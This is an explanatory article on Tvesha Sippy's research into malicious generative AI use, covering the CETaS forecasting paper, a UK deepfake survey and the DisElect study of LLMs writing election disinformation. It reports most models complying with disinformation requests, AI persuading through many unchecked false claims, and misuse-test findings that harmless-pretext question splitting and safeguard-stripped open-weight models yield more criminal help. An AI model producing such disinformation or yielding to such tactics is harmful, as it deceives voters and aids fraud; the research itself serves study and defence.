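# Tvesha Sippy's research on the malicious use of generative AI: the CETaS paper, election disinformation and deepfakes

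## Tvesha Sippy's career and the studies she co-wrote

Tvesha Sippy is a researcher who has studied the misuse of generative AI at the Alan Turing Institute in London, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio, video or code on request. They include large language models (LLMs), such as the ones behind ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text to produce their own. A malicious actor is a person or group that sets out to cause harm. A fraudster, for example, can use generative AI to clone a relative's voice, and a hostile state can use it to fill social media with invented news about an election. The cloned voice is a deepfake, which is audio, an image or a video that someone has made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. The invented news is disinformation, which is false information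 that people spread to deceive.

Sippy co-wrote three studies of the malicious use of generative AI, which appeared between July 2024 and March 2025. Her co-authors and methods differ between studies, and only one was published by the Institute's security research centre, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS).

### Accountancy, economics and Indian policing

Sippy worked on tax and police reform before she studied the malicious use of generative AI. According to *Tvesha Sippy*, an undated staff biography from Artha Global, a policy research organisation in Mumbai, she has a Bachelor of Commerce from Narsee Monjee College, completed her chartered accountancy, and worked at Ernst and Young on international taxation and transfer pricing (the prices that branches of one company charge each other across borders). She also has a postgraduate degree from the Meghnad Desai Academy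 of Economics, where she wrote a thesis on the links between the climate and refugee crises and helped a professor research women's access to finance in India. She then joined the IDFC Institute, an Indian think tank, to work on the country's criminal justice system, and later became an Associate at Artha Global.

Sippy co-wrote two IDFC Institute studies of police in the state of Madhya Pradesh. The longer one, *Police Training and Motivation Perception Survey Report* (Kapoor, Hawken and colleagues, 2023), surveyed newly recruited Deputy Superintendents of Police, who supervise inspectors and constables in one part of a district. She is one of its eight authors, four of them from IDFC. The team sent a questionnaire over WhatsApp to 128 recruits in March 2019, after their year at the police academy, and to another 37 in July 2019, after they had finished the full two-year course. Recruits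 at the end of their academy year were least satisfied with classroom teaching, which they gave a mean score of 3.0 out of 5. Even after a year in the field, nearly 70% felt that they knew the technology of the job only partly or not at all. The team presented these results as perceptions, and the survey could not show whether the training made recruits worse officers. The other study, *Internal Communications, Motivation, and Agency in the Police Force* (Kapoor, Sinha and colleagues, 2021), concerned constables on COVID-19 duty.

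Her work moved towards online harm with a working paper for Artha Global, on which she is the first of four authors. *Institutional responses to digital harms* (Sippy, Hembram and colleagues, 2023) looked at how the Indian police and online platforms deal with violence against women committed through phones and the internet. Official records showed 4,242 cyber crimes against women in 2017 and 10,730 in 2021, a rise from about 0.67 to 1.62 per 100,000 women. The study did not rely too heavily on these figures, because about 65% of the cases were categorised as "others", which gave little information about what had happened, and the records left out women who had not gone to the police. It therefore added a rapid phone survey of women in two states and interviews with experts.

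Their main case shows what they meant by an institutional response. In January 2022 police arrested six people over Bulli Bai, an app on the code-sharing site GitHub that staged mock auctions of more than 100 Muslim women. The Delhi police had already registered a case over Sulli Deals, a similar app on GitHub, on 8 July 2021, after a complaint through the national cybercrime reporting portal. But they failed to catch the main offender for six months, and in that time he helped to build Bulli Bai. Drawing on press reports, the study blamed both the police, who gave crimes against minorities low priority, and GitHub, which had not answered police requests for information since July and escaped liability because it took the app down when asked. It recommended better training and technical capacity for the police and independent audits of the platforms' complaint systems.

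That paper, from January 2023, already describes Sippy as a former Associate. By July 2024 she was working at the Alan Turing Institute.

### Two programmes at the Alan Turing Institute

Sippy's Turing studies come from two parts of the Institute. One is CETaS, which aims to inform UK security policy through interdisciplinary research on emerging technology and writes largely for people in government, intelligence and policing. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* covered the centre's 2026 showcase in London, where its director, Alexander Babuta, opened with a talk on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself.

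The other is the Public Policy Programme. Its online safety team's projects include the Online Harms Observatory, according to the Alan Turing Institute's profile of Angus Williams, a data scientist on the team and first author on the election study below.

*Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), written for CETaS, examines when generative AI might sharply increase the danger from people who already mean harm. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of the British public. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of both models and readers.

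| Study | Date | Sippy's co-authors | Programme | Method | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janjeva and colleagues | 30 July 2024 | Ardi Janjeva, Sarah Mercer, Anna Gausen | CETaS | Synthesis of literature and the views of government practitioners | When could generative AI greatly increase the risk from malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning? |
| Sippy and colleagues | July 2024 | Florence Enock, Jonathan Bright, Helen Margetts | Public Policy | Online survey of 1,403 UK adults, 31 May to 5 June 2024 | How many people meet deepfakes, and what do they think of them? |
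| Williams and colleagues | 17 March 2025 | Angus Williams, Liam Burke-Moore, Ryan Sze-Yin Chan, Florence Enock, Federico Nanni, Yi-Ling Chung, Evelina Gabasova, Kobi Hackenburg, Jonathan Bright | Public Policy, with the Turing's Research Engineering Group and the Oxford Internet Institute | Test of 13 LLMs; experiments with 2,340 people | Will LLMs help with election disinformation, and can people tell the result from human writing? |

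Enock and Bright worked on both the deepfake survey and the election study, so both seem to come from one group. Sippy is the only person who worked on all three studies. She is listed first on the deepfake survey, third on the CETaS paper and sixth on the election study. The order of names is a weak guide to who designed an experiment or wrote a passage, and the findings are the teams' joint work.

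The deepfake survey is also the closest to her Indian work. Sippy and colleagues asked respondents which remedies they would support, including more training for police who investigate deepfakes and a requirement that platforms report how many harmful deepfakes they host. The working paper on India had made much the same demands of the police and the platforms.

Sippy is not a named author of CETaS's *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025), although people often group it and the centre's reports on AI and elections with her work. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* identifies Joe Burton, a professor of international security there, as lead author and Ardi Janjeva as another author, while the university's research catalogue cites the report as Burton (2025). Neither mentions Sippy. The confusion is understandable, since Janjeva was also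 first author of the 2024 paper that Sippy co-wrote. Her elections study is the one by Williams and colleagues, which was published in *PLOS ONE* and does not list CETaS among its authors' affiliations.

### Three layers of evaluation

The CETaS paper and the election study share an idea from a Google DeepMind group about how to judge whether an AI system is dangerous. In October 2023, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues argued in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that testers were looking too narrowly at the systems themselves. They called for sociotechnical evaluation, which assesses risk by considering a system's capabilities, how people use it and the society around it together.

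They borrowed the argument from safety engineering. In industries that handled hazardous materials in tightly controlled processes, engineers used to assess safety by asking how each component could fail and adding up the answers. This method fails where software and people interact freely, because their interaction can cause harm even when every part works as designed. For example, an LLM works as intended when it writes a fluent news article on request, but whether the article does any damage depends on who asked for it, where it goes and who reads it.

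Weidinger and colleagues therefore proposed three layers of evaluation, each of which takes in more of the context:

- **Capability:** what the system and its technical parts can do, including what it produces when prompted and what its training data contain.
- **Human interaction:** what happens when people use the system or come across its output.
- **Systemic impact:** what happens to institutions and to society at large once the system is in wide use.

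Williams and colleagues, for example, used a scenario in which someone wants voters in one area to believe that the date of the vote has changed. An evaluator at the capability layer asks an LLM to write the news article and social media posts that would spread the claim, and records whether it writes them or explicitly refuses. This shows what a malicious actor could get from the model, but not whether anyone would believe the claim.

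The evaluator needs people for that. At the human interaction layer, researchers can show volunteers the posts and ask whether a person or a machine wrote them. They could also ask whether the volunteers believe the new date, or whether an "AI-generated" label changes their minds. The answers can differ, since a reader may think a person wrote a post and still not believe what it says.

The systemic layer covers effects on the election and the public, such as whether enough people stay at home to matter and whether voters begin to doubt genuine notices from the council. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that effects on this scale depend on things that no test of a model can capture, such as the norms by which people share information and whether there are institutions that check facts or speak with authority. A crude forgery could do more harm in a town where nobody trusts the council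 than a perfect one would in a town where the local paper corrects it within the hour. This layer is also the hardest to study, because the effects are slow and have many causes besides AI.

The DeepMind group did not rank the layers or say that evaluators must take them in order, and the boundaries between them are loose. Adversarial testing, in which a tester tries to provoke a model into harmful output, normally measures capability. But if the evaluator also records how much trouble the tester had, the test measures human interaction too, because it shows how much difficulty a malicious user would face.

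Weidinger and colleagues also surveyed existing safety evaluations and put them in a public repository. According to *The growing importance of AI evaluation in addressing security risks*, an article from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, 85.6% of the evaluations dealt with capability, 5.3% with human interaction and 9.1% with systemic impact. These figures date from October 2023, before most of today's models existed, so they may not describe the field now. They also don't account for the size or quality of each evaluation, and one large experiment with human readers may be worth more than a dozen small benchmarks. Still, the imbalance was so wide that a different way of counting would probably not have removed it, and it explains why a study with human subjects had something to add.

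Williams and colleagues explicitly place their work within this framework. Their test of 13 models belongs to the capability layer, and their experiments with readers belong to the human interaction layer. They name public mistrust as a subject for the systemic layer but do not measure it. The deepfake survey is somewhat relevant to that layer because it measured how much respondents trust what they see and hear online, but a single survey cannot show whether deepfakes caused their answers.

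In the middle layer, Williams and colleagues studied the people whom disinformation is meant to fool. In the CETaS paper, Janjeva and colleagues instead studied the potential malicious users, asking whether criminals or terrorists are ready to adopt generative AI at all and what in the wider environment might make that more likely. A model's test scores cannot answer these questions, so Janjeva and colleagues consulted practitioners in government.

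## The CETaS paper on when generative AI helps malicious actors

*Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* is a forecast. Janjeva and colleagues covered three areas: malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning. For each, they described how far malicious actors had adopted generative AI by mid-2024, what commonly held them back, and how they might use it in future.

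The paper's central idea is the inflection point, which CREST, in its 2025 summary of the research, describes as a moment when risk rises non-linearly because of a technological breakthrough, a change in regulation or a new application. For example, a model might get a little better at programming every year. As long as it only saves time for people who can already write malicious software (malware), the number of attackers stays about the same. If the model then becomes able to write working malware for someone who can't program, the number of potential attackers jumps. The model may have improved no more that year than the year before, so a forecaster who only extrapolated its test scores would miss the jump.

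### Readiness to adopt

Janjeva and colleagues looked at malicious actors' readiness because they thought earlier studies had focused on technological change. CREST's summary lists readiness alongside the actors' preferences and group dynamics. A fraud gang that sends thousands of messages a day, for example, loses almost nothing if a few come out wrong, so it has good reason to try a chatbot early. For a terrorist cell planning a single attack, one mistake could ruin the plan, and its members may worry that the company behind the chatbot records their questions.

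Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) made a similar case in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk*, arguing that evaluators must analyse how attackers adopt a model and how much damage they could do, as well as measuring what the model can do. The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* made a simpler forecast that criminals would highly likely adopt generative AI at the same pace as everyone else, with a few innovative groups ahead of the rest. That is a reasonable default, but it doesn't account for the differences between groups such as the gang and the cell.

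Readiness is much harder to observe than capability. Anyone with access to a model can test it, but criminals hide what they do. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that even incident reports rarely specify which AI model an offender used. This is a good reason to ask practitioners, who see cases and intelligence that researchers do not.

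The forecast relies on practitioners, who can describe plausible ways for AI to help an attacker, and this helps officials know what to watch for. But practitioners' views can't establish how often attackers use AI, how likely an inflection point is in a given year, or whether AI caused an attack that might have happened anyway. Practitioners also know most about the cases that authorities detected, which may not include the most careful offenders.

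### Malicious code

Sarah Mercer, the second author of the CETaS paper, had studied malware only weeks earlier. In *Generative AI in Cyber Security*, Mercer and Watson (2024) reported that some specialists feared AI would produce sophisticated new threats, while others thought it merely automated the assembly of malicious code already on the internet. The difference matters for defence because software that recognises known malware is more likely to catch rearranged existing code than truly new code. The edited version, CETaS's *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), also covers AI's use in writing harmless code and the balance between attackers and defenders.

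In January 2024, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre assessed how much AI would help attackers of different skill levels with each part of an attack. It expected clear gains in social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords or access), with the least skilled attackers gaining most, from a low base. For malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), it saw a realistic possibility that AI would help the most capable attackers, and it expected minimal help for the middle group and moderate help for novices. It thought AI would give little or no help with lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to the rest of a network. In its own forecast, the UK Government likewise expected criminals to have less success with novel malware than with scams before 2025.

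The inflection points CREST lists in this area are AI systems that generate sophisticated malware autonomously, cooperate in malicious teams or use advanced programming tools. Criminals in the UK do not seem to have reached them in 2025. According to the National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026), AI-generated malware continued to improve incrementally, but cybercriminals' overall capabilities did not increase that year. Harm increased because of a few very damaging ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the UK economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Some criminals had more success with social engineering than before, and native English speakers had an advantage in it that did not come from AI.

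The capability itself has advanced faster. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that CETaS's director discussed at the 2026 showcase, comes close to the first of these inflection points. This does not show that criminals have a comparable model, and Computer Weekly reported that the director was optimistic even as he described it. But the National Crime Agency's assessment covers 2025, with some intelligence up to March 2026, so we can't assume its reassuring finding about capabilities applies to attackers with access to later models.

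In its May 2025 update, the NCSC also judged that developers rushing to release new models would almost certainly put speed ahead of adequate cyber security, which would increase the threat from criminals and capable state-linked groups. Attackers could then benefit from the spread of AI without using it themselves, because more organisations would be running badly protected systems.

### Radicalisation

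For radicalisation, the inflection points concern how well AI systems interact with people. CREST names better social awareness and persuasiveness, which would make the systems useful for extremist messaging, and improvements in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer. A propagandist who now writes one message for thousands of readers could then use AI to hold a conversation with each reader, tailored to that reader's grievances.

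Some of this has begun. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced AI, has reported an increase in models' persuasive capabilities, though changing someone's political opinion is very different from persuading them to commit violence. A separate CREST article on extremists' use of AI describes people recommending tools with fewer safety measures to each other and, in effect, teaching others to get round restrictions. This is direct evidence of readiness among at least some extremists, but it does not show how many people they have recruited as a result.

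Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, was unsure how far terrorist groups would adopt generative AI. He thought the most likely effect was a slower, general "social degradation", in which online disinformation feeds polarisation and hostility and might eventually lead to violence. Computer Weekly also covered this process. Hall saw no role for terrorism law in addressing it, because the link between any piece of AI content and a later attack would be too indirect. The CREST article also uses the term "social degradation", and its example is what happened online less than three hours after the Southport murders of 29 July 2024, the day before CETaS published its paper.

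If Hall is right, distrust could build up over years without any visible jump in risk, so looking for an inflection point may be the wrong way to detect this harm. The social awareness that would help extremists is also useful in marketing and fundraising, as CREST notes, which makes it hard to deny to extremists alone.

### Weapon instruction and attack planning

In this area, the inflection points mostly involve connecting generative AI to other systems. CREST lists the ability to adapt to context, integration with narrow AI tools (systems built for a single task) and automated targeting systems. A model that only repeats general information adds little to what a search engine offers. It would be more dangerous if it could adjust its advice to a person's circumstances and pass work to specialised software, even if its general knowledge were no greater.

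The UK Government forecast that by 2025 generative AI could enhance terrorists' weapons development, as well as their propaganda, recruitment and funding. There is little evidence that it has done so. The National Crime Agency assessed that in 2025 organised crime groups were increasingly using people with chemical or scientific expertise to produce drugs, and were highly likely making more use of drone experts. They would have less need to hire specialists if written instructions were enough. Drug production differs from terrorism, and a gang with money can buy skills that a lone attacker can't, but the comparison indirectly suggests that practical experience was a real barrier in 2025.

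Trends are also hard to measure when attacks are rare. A country may see so few in a year that one more or one fewer is not evidence of AI's effect. Intelligence on what plotters ask for and where they get stuck is therefore likely to be more useful in this area than counts of attacks.

### Overreliance and decentralised training

Some of the risk comes from changes in society that malicious actors don't control. CREST's summary lists demographic shifts, human overreliance on AI and decentralised training. People who grow up with generative AI may depend on it more, which would change how they use it and gradually affect their technical competence. This could weaken both attackers and defenders. A criminal who never learned to program would be helpless when a model refused a request, and a company whose staff had lost the same skill might be slower to notice an intrusion. The National Crime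 Agency describes a related generational change, with younger offenders almost certainly more attuned to exploiting the integration of online and offline life for criminal gain.

Decentralised training makes AI harder to oversee. A company normally trains a large model in data centres that it owns or rents, so a government knows whom to regulate. New training algorithms need far less communication between machines, which makes it practical to spread the work over many sites and owners. Prime Intellect, for instance, trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), on computers around the world. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, treat this shift as a challenge for the technical governance of AI.

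For now, criminals have an easier route because many developers publish their models' parameters. Anyone can download one of these open-weight models and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that the performance gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years, so the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove are also getting closer to the best.

Janjeva and colleagues urged national security and law enforcement bodies to work out how malicious actors' methods may evolve with generative AI, and to monitor emerging threats before they mature. CREST explains that this means combining tests of what models can do with intelligence-led assessments of how malicious actors operate. For example, a detective may know that romance fraudsters spend most of their time keeping up conversations with victims. An evaluator can then test whether a model helps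 with that, instead of guessing what criminals want.

### Gradual change or an inflection point

The National Crime Agency's assessment gives grounds for both worry and scepticism about AI's effect on crime. Its director general writes that technology is "driving a large-scale transformation" of serious and organised crime. Yet of the nine threats the agency tracks, only drugs, organised immigration crime and illicit finance increased in 2025. Fraud and cybercrime, where one would first expect AI to make a difference, did not increase.

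The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated that fraud rose by 7.6% in the year to September 2025, which was not a statistically significant change. A sceptic could argue that fraud would have risen more sharply if AI had pushed it past an inflection point. Someone more worried could reply that the number of frauds is the wrong measure. Losses from investment fraud rose by 55% in the first half of 2025, to £97.7 million, and the agency judged that the harm from both fraud and cybercrime had increased. AI may also have changed who commits crimes, and how, without yet changing the total.

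Neither set of figures isolates the effect of AI. The evidence from 2025 suggests a gradual rise more than a sudden one, but it is weak evidence about 2026, when models could do considerably more.

The assessment also shows a gap in the 2024 paper. The agency found AI most visible in fraud and the production of child sexual abuse material, neither of which is among the three areas that Janjeva and colleagues chose. The finding fits their own reasoning, since fraudsters and abusers can use realistic text and images straight away, whereas someone planning an attack needs much more.

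### *AI and Serious Online Crime*

CETaS examined these crimes in *AI and Serious Online Crime* (2025). Burton, Janjeva and their two co-authors spent four months consulting and interviewing people in government, industry and law enforcement in the UK and Europe. According to the abstract, criminal use of AI "remains at an early stage", but there was widespread evidence of a substantial acceleration in financial crime, child sexual abuse material, phishing and romance scams. The authors attributed this acceleration to AI's ability to automate crime, increase its volume and exploit people's psychological vulnerabilities. They were also concerned that criminals were using new Chinese open-weight models with fewer safeguards.

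On 12 March 2025, CETaS and the research project PROBabLE Futures held a workshop that covered several cases of malicious AI use. Lawal and Jones recount in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* that an employee in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call in which the senior executives were deepfakes. Romance scammers were using LLMs to test different phrasings and to talk with several victims at once in different languages. Researchers had collected 3,512 AI-made abuse images from one dark web forum, and 90% were realistic enough for assessors to treat them under the same law as real ones.

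Later figures on abuse material are consistent with this. The National Crime Agency reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds such material and has it removed, discovered 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025 and placed 65% of them in Category A, the most severe. The agency also says phishers use AI to tailor emails in bulk, which helps the emails get past filters, and to translate scripts well enough that victims find the fraud harder to recognise. This evidence gives stronger grounds for concern than the paper's interviews alone, although it comes from the cases that investigators found.

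### Action on the recommendations by late 2026

The main recommendation was an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency's National Cyber Crime Unit. According to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI Crime Taskforce* (2025), the Home Office would fund the taskforce, which would collect data from police forces, keep a central database of the AI tools that criminals misuse, and map the bottlenecks that slow criminals' adoption of them. The last task is close to the 2024 paper's work on barriers, since police who know what is holding criminals back can try to keep those barriers in place.

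The National Crime Agency told The Stack, a technology news site, that it would closely examine the recommendations. It added that one of its directors, Alex Murray, was already overseeing a strategy on criminal use of AI as the first national policing lead for the subject. The agency's account of its work in 2025 and early 2026 does not mention an AI Crime Taskforce. It does mention a multi-agency Online Crime Centre, which the government announced in March 2026. The centre has a wider purpose, and the agency links it to work such as sharing data on blocked SIM cards to find fraudulent accounts.

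The authors also wanted the agency to publish regular intelligence assessments of how criminals misuse AI. Its 2026 assessment partly meets this aim. It has passages on AI's current and future use, but it is an annual survey of all organised crime rather than part of a series dedicated to AI misuse.

The CETaS paper's call for the police to adopt AI quickly has made more progress. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reported plans for a national hub to speed up investigations and automate administrative work, which could free up 3,000 officers. But the paper called for the police to use AI to disrupt criminal networks as well as to save officers' time.

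Ministers have mostly answered questions about AI-enabled crime by pointing to legislation. In November 2025, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones cited the illegal content duties in the Online Safety Act and new criminal measures against creating sexually explicit deepfake images, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime* (2025). A month earlier, the Ministry of Justice said that a group of senior criminal justice officials was considering the risks, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The CETaS paper had acknowledged that laws might deter criminals in the long run, but argued that a more direct approach was necessary.

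The clearest progress was on testing. The authors had asked the AI Security Institute to make fraud an immediate priority, and in February 2026 Mai and colleagues at the Institute published tests of 14 LLMs on romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. One of those colleagues, Anna Gausen, co-wrote the 2024 CETaS paper. The Institute has also adopted that paper's vocabulary. Its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes the Institute's research as a way to "identify whether inflection points have been reached".

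Mai and colleagues worked with law enforcement and policy experts to divide each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and to write two questions for each stage. They worded one version of the questions with an openly criminal purpose and another with a harmless pretext, such as research. This produced 20,088 tests, each configured differently. Another LLM graded the answers on two six-point scales, one for whether a criminal could use the material and one for whether it improved on an ordinary web search.

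On the first scale, 88.5% of answers were refusals or generic information, and 5.6% contained material that was ready to use or better. For "uncensored" models, which had been retrained to remove their safeguards, that share was 22.5%. Splitting a crime into harmless-sounding questions also got more help than stating the purpose openly.

Mai and colleagues concluded that the current risk from text generation was relatively minimal. But their overall figure is an average across models and ways of asking, and a criminal can choose the combination that works best, so the result for uncensored models is probably a better guide to what a determined offender could do. The questions were also fixed in advance, whereas a real user would follow up on a promising answer. The tests covered only text, so they could not measure the risk of a fraud like the one in Hong Kong, which depended on video. The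 Institute was recruiting researchers to build tests for video, audio and AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own.

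## Testing language models on election disinformation

In an August 2024 preprint on election disinformation, Williams and colleagues tested readers as well as models. The preprint lists Sippy as one of six equal contributors and credits her with work on the methodology, investigation, software, data and writing, but not with conceiving the study. A later study by Mai and colleagues tested what LLMs would write for a fraudster, but not how a potential victim would react.

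### Four stages and two subjects

A disinformation campaign needs enough authentic-looking text to suggest that many people share a view. During the 2016 US election, a 400-person team at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its peak. Williams and colleagues divided this kind of work into four stages that an LLM might take over. A news article makes the false claim, a fake social media account spreads it, a post from that account reacts to it, and replies agree with the post so that the public seems to care.

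They applied the four stages to false claims about voting arrangements, covering the date of the vote, where people can vote and what identification they can use. They also applied them to made-up news about MPs, such as an arrest over drugs or the misuse of campaign funds.

The team called the resulting set of prompts DisElect. They wrote a template for each stage and filled it with every combination of four claims, 50 towns or MPs, and a left-wing or right-wing persona for the supposed writer. The article template has no persona and the account template has no claim, so the stages differ in size:

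| Stage | Combinations | Prompts per subject |
|---|---|---|
| News article | 4 claims × 50 towns or MPs | 200 |
| Account | 50 towns × 2 personas | 100 |
| Post | 4 claims × 50 towns or MPs × 2 personas | 400 |
| Reply | 4 claims × 50 towns or MPs × 2 personas | 400 |
| Total | | 1,100 |

The two subjects have 2,200 malicious prompts in total. Another 50 prompts are benign questions about elections, which test whether a model avoids the topic altogether.

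Williams and colleagues ran these prompts on 13 LLMs, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024). They did not try to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards, so the results show what a malicious actor could get just by asking.

### Which requests the models refused

GPT-3.5 Turbo, itself one of the 13 models, sorted the answers into four classes: compliance, refusal, soft refusal and incoherent text. A soft refusal avoids the point of a request without declining it, for example by giving a neutral comment instead of a complaint.

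The team checked this automated judge against 100 answers they had labelled by hand. Its macro F1 score was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. F1 combines the share of the judge's labels that were right with the share of true cases it found, and the macro version gives every class equal weight, however rare. The judge did better on refusals. It found 98% of them, and 84% of the answers it labelled as refusals were refusals. The refusal rates are therefore probably a little too high, though 100 answers is a small sample.

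Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of prompts in any use case. Across all 13 models, the refusal rate was 6.8% for prompts about voting arrangements and 12.4% for prompts about MPs. Soft refusals were more common, at 21.4% and 17.5%, but they don't necessarily reflect caution. The five oldest models produced 83.5% of all soft refusals and incoherent answers, and these models often just wrote badly.

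The three models that did refuse were all much more likely to do so when the supposed writer was right-wing. They also refused more often when the target was a woman, and more often for Labour MPs than for Conservatives or others. On average, they refused most often for female Labour MPs and least often for male Conservatives. Williams and colleagues could not tell whether these differences came from the text on which the models first trained or from their later safety training. The models might also have been more likely to refuse to help someone write an honest right-wing post.

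According to the abstract, the models that refused malicious prompts also refused benign ones. The detailed results support this for Llama 2 and Gemma, but Gemini 1.0 Pro answered the benign questions while refusing many of the malicious ones, so even in 2023 a model could distinguish between them to some degree.

### Whether readers could tell

The team ran three experiments between March and June 2024, each with 780 UK adults. Experiments 1a and 1b both used texts about an MP accused of misusing campaign funds, with a left-wing persona in 1a and a right-wing persona in 1b. Experiment 2 used texts falsely claiming that the date of local elections had changed, with a right-wing persona, and all its participants lived in London.

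Each participant saw text from only one model. At each of the four stages, they read 15 items from that model and 15 written by another team of researchers, in random order, and marked each as human or AI.

Humanness is the share of judgements in which people label AI-written text as written by a human. For example, if 60 people each judge 15 posts from one model and answer "human" in 540 of the 900 judgements, the model's humanness for posts is 60%.

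Nine of the 13 models had an average humanness above 50%. Llama 3 had the highest, at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. The mean across models was 53% in experiment 1a, 48% in 1b and 44% in experiment 2, which covered local voting. The subject may not be the only reason the models were least convincing in experiment 2. Some of Llama 2's answers in experiments 1b and 2 were refusals, which readers could easily recognise as AI, and the Londoners in experiment 2 were reading about their own city.

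Williams and colleagues treat humanness above 50% as a sign that people can't tell AI text from human text. This threshold is weak evidence by itself, because people who answered "human" for 55% of the AI items and 75% of the human ones would still be telling them apart to some extent. Comparing the two rates is more informative. In both MP experiments, but not in the one about voting, participants on average labelled text from Llama 3 and Gemini as human more often than text that people had written.

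The more human a model's text seemed to participants, the less human the human-written text beside it seemed, a strong negative correlation (−0.92). The study's design explains part of this, because participants probably expected about half the items to be AI, so each AI item they accepted as human made them more likely to reject a human one. But the authors also saw the correlation as a possible sign that convincing AI text could undermine trust in honest writing.

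The experiment made AI text easier to detect than it is in ordinary life in some ways and harder in others. Participants knew they were looking for AI text, and with 15 items from the same model in front of them, they could notice repeated phrases. Someone scrolling through social media is less alert but can see clues that the experiment left out, such as an account that is two days old and has no followers.

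The models tested are now old. Newer models in the study generally scored higher on humanness (the correlation between a model's age and its score was −0.82), so current models would probably do at least as well. Their refusal rates are harder to predict because they depend on how each developer chooses to train its models. The old results still matter for open-weight models, since anyone who downloaded Llama 3 in 2024 can keep using it.

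### The cost of writing

Williams and colleagues estimated that 10 news articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from human writers and $0.30 from Gemini. They based the first figure on a 2017 report that a Chinese content service charged about $15 for an article of 500 to 800 words. They estimated that running Llama 3 on a rented machine would cost $9, and noted that smaller models could run on an ordinary computer for almost nothing. Several of these smaller models were close to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in humanness.

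The estimate covers only the cost of writing articles. It leaves out the cost of the accounts, of keeping them from being banned, and of anyone who checks the output. It also assumes that full articles would be as convincing as the ones in the study, although DisElect asks only for an article's first two sentences. The saving on text is probably very large, but text may be a small part of the total cost. The 400 people at the Internet Research Agency each published only two or three pieces per week, which suggests that they spent much of their time on other things.

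### Persuasion and votes

Text that passes as human is not necessarily persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people in the UK discuss policies by text with an AI or a human, and measured how much their agreement with the policies changed. When the researchers limited the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds, people rated it as more human-like, but its persuasive effect fell by about 4 percentage points. Kobi Hackenburg also worked on the DisElect study.

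Without those limits, the AI beat every group of people in the study. It moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. Its main advantage seems to have been that it made more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation compared with about 12 under the limits. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. The ability to persuade people with many claims, whether or not they are true, is more useful for spreading disinformation than the ability to sound human.

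However, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team contacted again 5 to 10 months later. Participants had also agreed to take part in the conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a stranger online would rarely get that much time from a voter.

Other experiments support the basic finding. Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 19,145 participants, found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign adverts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well as attitudes. Votes for a candidate seem harder to change. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a study of US voters in which Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points towards Donald Trump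 after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, but the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

The best evidence on everyday use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. They concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Their experiment covered only one policy, and the result might differ for a subject that people discuss every day, since the chatbot would have more opportunities to argue.

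The US midterm elections of November 2026 also suggest that attention is the main obstacle. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that when one campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those targeted replied. He also argues that Republicans, who paid for about 90% of AI-generated adverts, did worse than the polls had predicted. This argument is much weaker, since an election result has many causes and the adverts might have prevented a bigger defeat.

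These studies are a better guide to DisElect's claims about MPs than to its claims about voting. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. A false polling date is a deception that needs to work for only a few days. A voter who believes it may stay at home while still supporting the same party, an effect that none of these persuasion experiments measured.

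### AI in the elections of 2024 and 2025

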